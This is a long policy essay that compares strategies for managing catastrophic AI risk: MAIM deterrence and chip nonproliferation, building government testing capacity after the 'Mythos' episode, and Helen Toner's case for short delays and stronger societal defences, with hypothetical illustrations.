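"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that great powers are already close to this standoff. Frontier data centres are large, expensive and hot, which makes them hard to put underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. Governments could make the standoff safer by discussing which projects would provoke them and how they would first respond. The paper also recommends inspections and building data centres away from cities. It warns governments against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection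 as an escalation.

Nonproliferation supports this arrangement by keeping the number of players small. A government might watch two or three foreign projects closely enough to threaten them, but it could not watch fifty that closely. Competitiveness matters because a state needs intelligence services, cyber forces and an AI industry of its own before others will take its threats seriously. It also needs chips, and the authors want the United States to make more of them at home because China could blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced ones.

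Deterrence is supposed to help nonproliferation in turn by slowing the AI race. Companies in an all-out race would have little patience for security measures that slowed them down, and governments that feared losing might not require them. A slower race would leave more time for testing and for catching smugglers.

### Where the parts agree, and where they don't

Chip tracking is the best example of a measure that serves the whole strategy. Suppose an American company sells 20,000 advanced chips to a data centre in an allied country. With location checks, officials could notice if 500 of them were diverted to a reseller who doesn't vet customers. That would help keep the chips from a terrorist group or a criminal business.

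The same records could help rival states trust an agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed not to start a certain kind of AI project, each would want to know how many chips the other had and whether they were all in declared locations. Hendrycks and Khoja list location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centres among the measures that could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. Tracking also helps competitiveness, because an exporter can sell more freely to friendly countries when it has some assurance that the chips will stay there.

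A record of where a data centre's chips are would also show a hostile state where to attack. Under MAIM that exposure is deliberate, since each side stays vulnerable to the other, but the company that owns the data centre might reasonably object to having its property left exposed for that purpose.

The parts of the doctrine conflict when it comes to selling chips to gain market share. Sales fund the next generation of chips and may persuade foreign companies to build their products on American technology. They also create more owners, resellers and places from which chips can go missing. If the buyer is Chinese, the sale also strengthens a competitor's AI industry, so even an official concerned only with competitiveness would have to weigh the chipmaker's revenue against the US lead in AI.

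Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China would have most to fear from a large gap between its AI capabilities and America's. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good, the United States probably could not disempower China, so China would have less reason to attack American data centres. Selling chips to China could therefore make sabotage less likely, though it would reduce the American lead. Strict export controls would do the opposite. A government that adopted the full doctrine would still need to decide which of these results it wanted most.

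Security for model weights creates a similar conflict. A company trying to keep criminals out would want the strongest protection it could get. Delaney points out that someone who favours MAIM should not want American companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because MAIM requires that rival states be able to see into AI projects and disrupt them. If they could do neither by hacking, they might bomb the projects instead.

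Companies could aim only for security good enough to stop terrorists, but that target is difficult in practice. Criminals buy and copy methods that state hackers invented, and a government that steals a model may guard it badly. A model deliberately left within reach of one foreign intelligence service could end up with people whom nobody can deter.

### Objections to the threat of sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney's article and the MIRI essay appeared within months of the strategy, and both reject MAIM as an effective form of deterrence. Much of their criticism concerns red lines, the points at which a state would carry out its threat.

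AI development moves in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a distinct event that other countries can usually see. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what level of American progress China would act, and worry that the United States could keep advancing without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a specific red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He calls this an "intelligence recursion" because each generation of AI would build the next.

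The MIRI essay describes several problems with that line. The process might move too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond. Even if it took months, a state that waited until fully automated research had begun would be acting at nearly the last possible moment. An earlier line would be hard to draw, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less.

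The essay also argues that the strategy's reasoning is circular. Threatening sabotage is supposed to give a state the leverage to demand inspections, but the state would need inspections to know when its threat applied.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise lines. Nobody has published exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response, and rivals have been careful anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, and they think governments could clarify their limits through regular talks. If talks failed, the other side would learn from a minor act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

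The reply is convincing about precision but weaker about detection. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, however vague the warning beforehand. But the share of research that AI does inside a company can rise from half to nearly all without any visible event. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer on inspections is that spies already watch foreign AI projects and don't need permission. That might be enough at first, though it leaves a lot of room for mistakes.

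Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. A developer whose training run is attacked can restart from an earlier saved copy. The MIRI essay cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, which probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also gives a first-hand account of exercises in which players act out a contest over superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other while both carried on at a slower pace. Sabotage has not yet halted AI development in these exercises, although the essay notes that the sample is small.

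In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of attack gives a state any reason to stop its programme. A government loses the programme whether it halts in response or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that kept pursuing it would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. It might choose less alarming methods to avoid an attack. If it hardened its data centres and refused to talk, other governments would at least learn its intentions. These benefits are real, but they fall short of the stable balance that the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

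The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American superintelligence rather than that response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert methods, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

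Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for a danger that comes from the race itself. States will fear a rival's superintelligence with or without a doctrine, and frightened states with poor information may attack early. Agreed steps and better information should make that less likely. The argument works if governments adopt the talks and inspections along with the threats. A government that adopted only the idea that rival data centres are legitimate targets would increase the danger.

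Delaney later estimated a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he put the chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at another 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but the odds fall quickly when a strategy needs several things to go right. Even at 80% for each step, the combined chance would be only about 51%.

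Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives that depend less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) focuses on making the systems that AI depends on more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

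### Nonproliferation without MAIM

Most of the nonproliferation measures would still be useful if deterrence failed. Wildeford and Delaney reject MAIM but endorse the strategy's measures on nonproliferation and competitiveness. Licensing chips, guarding weights and screening requests all make it harder for a terrorist to get help from a model, regardless of what the United States and China threaten to do to each other. Information security might even improve, because companies would no longer have a strategic reason to leave their systems open to foreign spies.

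Cooperation with China seems most likely to suffer. Controls meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists will have gaps if a major producer of chips and models stays outside them. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary rivals will accept inspections only under pressure, and that mutual vulnerability could supply that pressure. Yet the strategy also holds that every state has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. If so, China has a reason to cooperate on this even without a threat to its data centres.

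MAIM also seems unlikely to help with one of the most troublesome cases. Suppose a Chinese company published the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Terrorists everywhere could then use the model, but the release wouldn't be a bid for world dominance, and it might involve no automated AI research. The proposed red line would not cover it. American officials would need some other way to persuade Beijing to prevent the release.

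Deterrence appears to rely more on nonproliferation than the other way round. The MIRI essay suggests repairing MAIM by moving its red lines to something easier to watch, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. To enforce such a limit, states would first need to know where the chips are, and compute security would provide that information. The repair has a major drawback, because it is meant to forestall advanced AI altogether, while Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep developing and using it.

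The nonproliferation part of the doctrine would not stop a rival from building superintelligence for itself. That is the best argument for keeping the wider doctrine, or at least for having some policy towards other states. But it doesn't show that chip tracking or safeguards must wait until governments agree on either.

### What governments have adopted

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks founded and directs, promotes the strategy as a package for policymakers to adopt. Governments have adopted parts of it, some before the paper was published. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the CHIPS Act of the same year funded new domestic chip factories.

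In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that agencies explore location checks on advanced chips, though it did not require the checks, and that they test frontier models for national security risks. The plan also encouraged developers to release open-weight models, which is in tension with the doctrine's goal of keeping the most dangerous weights private. The executive order of June 2026 then set up voluntary tests of frontier models for hacking risks.

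European law is more demanding on information and AI security. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to protect the models and the machines that run them with adequate cybersecurity. The EU passed the act in 2024, before the paper was published, so the paper can't have influenced it.

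No government appears to have adopted MAIM openly. Hendrycks and Khoja conceded in September 2025 that most people did not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expected attitudes to change as officials came to understand the danger.

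## The case for preparing government capacity before the next crisis

Several American policy writers focus on preparation rather than grand strategy, because expert staff, working tests, legal powers and public defences take longer to build than a crisis usually allows. A government can also hire virologists, write tests for new models and stockpile respirators without deciding whether it would sabotage a rival's data centre.

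Before Mythos, the Washington security think tank CNAS (2025) named situational awareness, policy agility and incident response as the capacities that government needed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins developed the idea most fully in *The Next Mythos Moments*, published in July 2026, three weeks after officials lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models. They argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case and that improvisation will work less well next time.

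### Why Mythos was easy

Software maintainers can usually fix a flaw soon after they learn of it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and patch weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start may have been all that such defenders needed. Anthropic also helped by raising the alarm itself and keeping the weights private.

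The problem was harder for organisations without Mozilla's engineers. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), Jam Kraprayoon points out that hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams. Giving them a powerful model won't make them secure unless someone also builds tools that fit their work and helps install them. Still, the basic remedy was a software update, which companies already knew how to make and distribute.

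### Biology, open weights and chips

Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect dangerous biological abilities to emerge much as hacking abilities did. Developers trained models to be good software engineers, and the models also became skilled at breaking into computers. The leading companies now want models that can do biological research, and a model that is good at that will probably also help people design biological weapons.

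Protecting a population against a biological attack requires vaccines, protective equipment and better-ventilated buildings, which take years of work and money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes scientific and technological progress, adds that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders. A model can supply the information and practical laboratory know-how that attackers mostly lack, but not the factories and equipment that defenders mostly lack. IFP concedes that experts still dispute how much AI helps novices, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. It argues for starting now anyway because the defences take so long to build.

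Open-weight models pose a different problem. Their developers cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards, which is the starting point of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such models. A reviewer therefore has to judge an open model as if it had no safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that this could set the bar for release prohibitively high, even for models that do far more good than harm.

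Their last case is a shortage of chips. If AI becomes essential to the American armed forces while chips are scarce, officials may regret having let companies sell so many abroad. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest encouraging companies to build data centres in the United States and close allies, and possibly capping exports to everyone else. They acknowledge critics' view that electricity is the real bottleneck, and they warn that a panicked government could keep more chips at home than the country has power to run. This case has less to do with proliferation than the other two, since the worry is mainly that America will run short. But as with open weights, officials cannot undo the decision later, which is what matters most to the argument.

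### Crackdown or nothing

An unprepared government facing one of these cases could overreact. Leicht and Phillips-Robins see signs of this in the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the one for new drugs, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Within weeks, the government had shut off public access to Anthropic's models over a weakness that the company said many other models shared. Without a published standard, whether a company can offer a model to the public may depend as much on its relations with the White House as on the model's safety.

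The government could also find that it has few or no options left. If the weights are already public or the chips are already abroad, even a determined president can do little. Starting a vaccine programme after the release may be the right decision, but it could still be too late.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that if civilian agencies have no staff or tests for a new kind of danger, leaders will turn to the intelligence agencies and the military, which do have experts. These agencies tend towards secrecy and central control, have traditionally had little to do with regulating American business, and have little sympathy for the open-source tradition in software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins can imagine them persuading a president to ban certain open models from American servers on the basis of secret tests that no company or outside researcher could challenge.

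They also warn of "governance by streetlight", named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Officials act on the dangers that come to their attention, so a danger that a developer conceals goes unregulated. The problem gets worse if companies suffer for speaking up. Suppose a developer finds that its next model has dangerous biological skills, and no law requires it to tell anybody. Its executives, having watched the government cut off Anthropic's customers, might well keep quiet, and health officials would lose months of preparation.

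That last argument seems to me the best, because it holds even if officials are sensible. Punishing companies for the dangers officials know about would teach companies to tell officials less.

### Four programmes

Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe in fairly general terms what government lacks. Four other sets of proposals are more specific, and most give a large role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In May 2026, Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* put CAISI's budget at less than $10 million.

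*After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls on Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year. IFP asks for the same sum and has recommended a staff of 184. It wants some of those staff to work inside the AI companies, and it wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

Both groups also want the government to decide in advance what would make it act. Rosen and Covino propose that the intelligence services work with CAISI to list observable signs that a capability is getting close to a dangerous level, each with a planned response, such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated cyber defence. A council of officials would meet when an incident passed a set level of severity, and could call on a reserve of outside experts who already had security clearances. The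 reserve is meant to get around government hiring, which Joe O'Brien of IAPS says is too slow for a crisis.

IFP's 23 recommendations are mainly about AI systems that do AI research, but many would be useful against other dangers too. IFP picked measures that would cost little, or bring other benefits, if AI research were never automated. It excluded any that would slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create an agency likely to be misused. Under the recommendations, CAISI would write guidelines with thresholds and the steps to take at each one. Nobody would have to follow them exactly, because IFP thinks most of the benefit would come from government and industry planning together.

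In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, argue that governments should regulate AI lightly for now while spending almost without limit on preparation. They assume that AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that building the ability to do so takes years.

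Winter and Bullock argue that a measure is worth funding even if there is a 95% chance that the money will be wasted. This follows only if the stakes are as high as they assume, and they leave others to defend that assumption. Readers who doubt it could still accept most of the measures they propose, which are cheap relative to national budgets: more testing, better-paid experts, stronger security for model weights, protection for whistleblowers and regular reports from developers.

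Winter and Bullock are sceptical of detailed rules written in advance because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. A Californian bill from 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying base model. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models are covered and update the definition as needed.

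Ball is less confident that any government agency can do the testing. For the months after Mythos, he proposed that CAISI, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. They would test each model without safeguards, with only the safeguards trained into it, and with the developer's outside filters added, then average the results. The threshold could never fall below the level of the best open-weight model, because withholding an ability that anyone could download would achieve little. In the longer term, he wants government-licensed private organisations to check developers' safety claims.

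The programmes also give the central role to different offices, which matters if Leicht and Phillips-Robins are right about the security agencies. Rosen and Covino want the director of national intelligence to bring together information about AI risks, with CAISI's help. IFP wants the Commerce Department to lead, with CAISI as the hub and the NSA contributing its knowledge of hacking. The June executive order, which left the decision on covered models to the NSA, was closer to Rosen and Covino's proposal.

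### How much to compel

Nearly everyone in this group supports more money and staff for testing, but they disagree about what developers should be required to do.

In early May, Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier reviewed the likely statutes in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) and doubted that the president could compel much under existing law. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets a president prioritise defence contracts, pay for the production of critical goods and collect some information from industry. They found no clear basis in it for making a company hand over a model for testing. They thought that using a law on economic emergencies or the Communications Act of 1934 would require readings that courts would probably reject.

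Ball and Frazier proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before release. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would warn CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, which could then draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, towns and companies protect themselves. They thought developers would agree because none would want to be the company that skipped the test and caused a wave of attacks.

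Their list did not include export-control law, which the Commerce Department used five weeks later to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This suggests that a government in a hurry will find some law to use, possibly one that nobody has thought through. The restriction doesn't refute their reading of the other statutes.

Rosen and Covino also rely mostly on agreement. CAISI would negotiate access to companies' internal models, which may be more capable than any on sale, and developers would promise some of their computing power for safety research. IFP goes further and wants Congress to require developers to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report serious incidents and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. It opposes requiring them to publish wider data on AI progress, which it would leave to the companies and to pressure from their employees.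 It is more willing to compel other businesses, and would make DNA synthesis firms screen their customers and make chipmakers build in location checks.

Winter and Bullock want mandatory reports to a federal agency, followed by outside audits. They consider the burden tiny. They say a rule that the Biden administration proposed but never completed would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. They also note that releasing a model like Mythos without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who reported the plan might have had no protection. They therefore support a bill that would protect staff who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

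Ball accepts a national law requiring developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, as California and New York already require, but he opposes a government veto. Winter and Bullock agree that private bodies should play a large part, but reply that someone has to license those bodies and remove bad ones. A group of companies that set its own safety standard would also have no way to force its members to comply.

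None of the four programmes explicitly proposes a government power to stop a release. ARI's *After Mythos*, a separate paper with the same title as the IAPS memo, proposes replacing voluntary oversight by developers with independent testing before release. Even compulsory testing may achieve little if the government lacks the capacity to do it, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed of one proposal. That proposal would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline, as it would with too few testers.

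Reporting duties have a similar weakness. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

### An illustration: the release of Hazel

In a hypothetical case, a small American company has trained a model called Hazel and plans to publish its weights in six weeks. Its own testers notice that people with no training in biology can use Hazel to correct mistakes in laboratory work with viruses, which they normally couldn't do.

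Suppose first that the government has prepared. The law requires the company to report such a finding to CAISI within three days. If the managers withhold it, an employee can report it without risking dismissal.

CAISI already has a test for this. The testers first remove Hazel's refusals. They call in virologists from the reserve, who already have clearances and can start that week. One group of volunteers works with Hazel, and another with the best open-weight model already available. After three weeks, it is fairly clear that Hazel helps novices a good deal more than the older model does, and most of the extra help seems to come from a small part of its training data.

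This puts Hazel over a threshold that CAISI published the year before. Suppose too that Congress has given the commerce secretary the power to delay a release for 90 days, subject to appeal in court, and the secretary uses it. During the delay, the company offers Hazel through its own servers to biologists whose identity it has checked, and trains a new version without the troublesome data. If the new version passes, the company can publish it.

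Other defences are already working. DNA suppliers screen their orders, and a central system of the kind Harvard's Belfer Center recommends looks for customers who split an order into harmless-looking pieces. Health officials test waste water and samples from travellers for unfamiliar pathogens, a programme for which IFP would budget $80 million a year. The national stockpile holds respirators. These defences don't make Hazel safe to publish as it stands, but they mean the secretary doesn't have to rely solely on restricting one model to prevent an epidemic.

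Now suppose nobody has prepared. The company has no duty to report, and its managers remember what happened to Anthropic. They add a few easily removed refusals to Hazel and keep the test results to themselves. Officials first hear of the problem five days before the release, when an executive at a rival company calls the White House.

CAISI's tests are for hacking. CAISI has two biologists, no agreed method for testing open models and no right to see the company's results. The White House asks an intelligence agency for help, and the agency returns a classified opinion that Hazel could be dangerous. The agency does not estimate how much more dangerous Hazel could be than the models people can already download, because nobody has had time to compare them.

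Officials then look for a legal power to stop the release. Some want to send another export-control letter, but the lawyers disagree about whether it would cover a company that gives its weights away to everyone, including Americans. With two days left, the president can ban a whole class of open models or let the release go ahead. A ban would take useful tools from universities and small firms without evidence that most of those models were dangerous. If the release goes ahead, copies of Hazel will be in dozens of countries by the weekend. Officials can start work on DNA screening and order respirators the next week, but will wait months or years for the results.

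The comparison rests on two assumptions that favour preparation. I assumed that the prepared government would get a clear test result, but real results may be unclear, because experts still disagree widely about how much AI helps novices. I also assumed that it could delay publication, a power that none of the four programmes includes. Without that power, CAISI could only show the company its findings and ask it to wait. Many companies would agree, but one with investors to satisfy and a competitor about to publish might not.

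The result also depends on where Hazel comes from. If the developer were Chinese, the 90-day delay and the duty to report would be useless. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether any given restriction on open models controls a capability or merely decides who can get it easily. In the Chinese case, American officials could still learn from the tests what they were facing, and the screening and stockpiles would still work. This is a reason to spend on defences first if there isn't enough money for everything.

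### Would governments use these powers too readily?

Someone who distrusts government might worry that a prepared ministry could delay any model it dislikes, and that once it has testers, thresholds and a budget, its officials will want to find dangers that justify them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May that officials with the power to compel vetting could block models to extract political concessions, for instance by asking a company to explain why its model disagreed with federal policy.

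Ball thinks a version of this worry applies even to honest officials. Software companies want to find flaws so they can fix them, but governments sometimes keep flaws secret so their spies can use them to break into foreign computers. A regulator with a veto would therefore have a reason to keep the best hacking models for the state. Ball asks Democrats to imagine the veto in Donald Trump's hands, and Republicans to imagine it in Kamala Harris's.

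Winter and Bullock consider the worry about abuse of new powers legitimate and admit they can't rule it out. But they argue that most of their proposals, such as reporting, testing, hiring and whistleblower protections, give officials knowledge and little power to coerce. Getting better at testing models, for example, does little to help a government oppress people. Because of the risk of abuse, they left broader emergency powers off their list, even though those would help most in a sudden catastrophe. They point to the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, where in their view officials used powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies against an American company over a contract.

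For the remaining risk they rely on oversight by Congress and the White House. Relying on Congress is sensible, but White House oversight is a weak safeguard because the abuses that Ball and the James Madison Institute describe would probably come from the White House. Courts, published standards and Ball's independent verifiers look like better protection against a president.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins agree that restraint is often the best policy for a new technology. They address people such as the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who dismiss most of these dangers as speculation, though even Sacks conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". When a threat looks imminent, opponents of regulation will sometimes lose the argument inside government, whatever the government's capacity. Leicht and Phillips-Robins advise these opponents to help design narrow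 measures now, because otherwise only broad ones will be available when that happens.

I find this argument persuasive about tests and expert staff. The government that issued the June directive had little of either, so a lack of capacity doesn't guarantee restraint. The argument is less persuasive about legal powers. A better test might have shown officials in June that the weakness in Fable was minor, whereas a ready-made power to block releases would only have let them act faster on the belief that it was serious.

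## The case for short delays and stronger defences

Even a government that carefully used its power to block releases could fail to keep a capability from spreading. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued this in spring 2025, more than a year before the June directive. Her essay partly responded to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which she thought made an unusually clear case for lasting denial.

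Toner agrees with most of the reasoning behind that case. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research, and those skills could eventually make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. There are enough terrorists that some will try. Nobody can reliably stop them now, and one successful attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. She rejects only the conclusion that a strict nonproliferation regime is the one way to manage this risk. She thinks such a regime would do a lot of damage to freedom and wouldn't work.

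### Two kinds of target

Toner's objection starts from how the costs of AI development change over time. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but once a developer has reached some level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing power. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, she gave the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012 that was very hard to build at the time and is now easy and cheap to reproduce. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) had earlier analysed this pattern formally.

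Policies can therefore target either the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. A government that wants to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI has a frontier target, and can watch the few organisations with the largest computing clusters. Terrorists planning such an attack don't need the best model available, because they can wait until a model that was once the best becomes cheap.

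Preventing misuse means controlling a fixed capability, which gets harder over time. The same tool may suit one kind of target but not another. For example, Toner is pessimistic about using features built into chips to stop terrorists, but thinks that with much more technical work these features might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

### A bomb that needs less and less uranium

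In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner*, Toner uses a nuclear analogy to show what falling costs would do to a control regime. She imagines that nuclear engineers keep finding ways to build a small bomb with less uranium and lower enrichment. At first, governments can still manage by tracking large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium that occur naturally in soil are enough for a bomb, and anyone with a big enough plot of land comes under suspicion. She pictures inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visiting a farmhouse because its owner has a couple of acres.

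Some invented numbers show how this could happen with AI. Suppose that training Alder, the imaginary model that can attack water plants, took 10,000 advanced chips, and that the number needed falls by two thirds each year. After three years, someone could train an equivalent model with about 370 chips. After five years it would take about 40, and after eight years, two. A regulator could begin by visiting a few dozen companies. By the fifth year it would have to license universities and medium-sized businesses, and by the eighth it would have to question individuals who had bought gaming computers.

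The inspections would also catch less. If inspectors overlook one owner in a hundred, they will probably miss nobody among 20 owners but about 10,000 among a million, any of whom could be a terrorist group. The government could try to make up for this by monitoring what people do on their computers, but that is even more invasive and easy for a determined group to evade.

Real costs may fall more slowly than in this example, which would give the regulator more time, but it would still have to choose between searching more people and accepting more gaps. Open-weight models make the problem worse, since someone who downloads one doesn't have to train their own.

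### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues that if terrorists are going to get these capabilities, people need some other protection from them. She objects that leaving the technology alone, as many supporters of open-source AI would then recommend, does nothing about the danger.

Her alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer. In its simplest form, this is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Suppose Alder's testers discover its abilities in January, and a model just as good at hacking is free to download 18 months later. Water companies then have 18 months to prepare, with a good idea of what attackers will soon be able to do.

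The buffer can start even earlier if experts can forecast the capability clearly and specifically enough to act on. A general worry about AI and bioweapons doesn't count. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind. She treats helping experts create more sophisticated threats as a separate problem, since it often involves specialised biological design tools.

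Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by making it end later or start sooner. Toner supports limited, targeted nonproliferation to make it end later. She values the usual practice of keeping the newest models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. The voluntary 30-day review in the June executive order could add a little time, perhaps enough to fix some software but not to build a vaccine factory.

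To make the buffer start sooner, she wants better forecasts, based partly on trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Forecasting creates extra time without denying anyone a model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called adaptation a crucial complement to measures that change which capabilities people can get. Toner's argument puts more weight on the deadline. That deadline may be close, because Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most.

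### What to do with the time

In cybersecurity, Toner would start with the organisations that run critical infrastructure. She proposes a very large programme to teach them what AI-assisted attacks will look like and help them change their security practices. Governments would also encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best models available, so that these are widely used before attackers have the same abilities. Because some attacks will succeed anyway, she also wants plans for keeping the economy running and recovering afterwards.

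The main difficulty is getting defences to the people who need them. A water plant may run on very old software and update its office computers separately from the machines that control its pumps. She told The Cognitive Revolution that a teenager with a new model can move much faster than thousands of such operators. She therefore expects a dangerous transition even if AI helps defenders more than attackers in the long run. Like Jam Kraprayoon, she thinks such operators need finished products more than they need the most capable model.

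Kapoor and Narayanan find some encouragement in the history of software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools and better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools mostly improved security. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also notes that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. It predicts that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk this time.

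For biosecurity, Toner wants the same defences as in the Hazel example: DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and disease surveillance. She would also fund treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine or broad-spectrum antivirals, and factories that can scale up production quickly. Much of the work has little to do with AI, and the FBI's ability to notice a plot early may matter more than any model. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers her lists only to show the scale of effort she has in mind.

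Better defences can also change which models are dangerous. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), whether a released capability exceeds the threshold of acceptable risk can depend on how resilient the society is at the time. If water companies have already fixed the flaws Alder can find, publishing Alder's weights will do much less harm. A threshold set years in advance could therefore become too strict, and officials would need to review it as defences improve.

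Nobody has much evidence yet of how well this would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested" and says the balance between AI's offensive and defensive uses is uncertain.

### Defences that take too long

The best reply from supporters of nonproliferation is that some defences can't be ready in time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin suggested to Toner that if amateurs could easily start new pandemics, fighting them might be so costly that the only option would be to prevent people from creating them. He had recently interviewed someone with a plan to make society very resilient to pandemics, but he thought the plan would be difficult to carry out and might not work.

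IFP's view that AI favours biological attackers supports him. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that this may hold even if public institutions have far more computing power than the attackers.

Toner answered that models will proliferate anyway, so the difficulty of adapting doesn't make denial any more likely to work. She also thinks people exaggerate how inevitable catastrophic misuse is. One reader had told her how easily someone could contaminate a water supply, and someone else had described making a bomb from things on sale beyond airport security. As far as she knew, nobody had done either. Police catch some plotters, models refuse to help others, and health officials might contain an outbreak before it became a catastrophe.

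These examples are only partly reassuring. They suggest that few people want to cause mass deaths, but the attacks need little expertise. AI would matter most to people who have the intention but lack the skill, and the examples don't show how many such people there are.

Toner's point that models will spread anyway is stronger, but a delay would still help. If a biological defence takes eight years to build and the buffer lasts three, people are exposed for five years. Controls that delay the capability by another two years would cut this to three. Starting work on the defence two years sooner would do the same without restricting anybody. Doing both would still leave people exposed for a year, so someone who feared a pandemic could reasonably want stricter controls than she does, at least while few people can build the model.

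Toner thinks much of this disagreement is about wording. The advocates who admit to her that they also fear AI takeover tend to expect progress so fast that controls would matter only briefly. They want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start, a position close to her own.

The argument for a short delay works well for cyberattacks, where defenders could fix many vulnerabilities in an extra year. It is less satisfying for biology, because an advocate who wants only two years of delay still has to explain what happens in the third year if no vaccine or other defence is ready.

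### Where the argument stops

Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international conflict, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could come too soon. For example, somebody might discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

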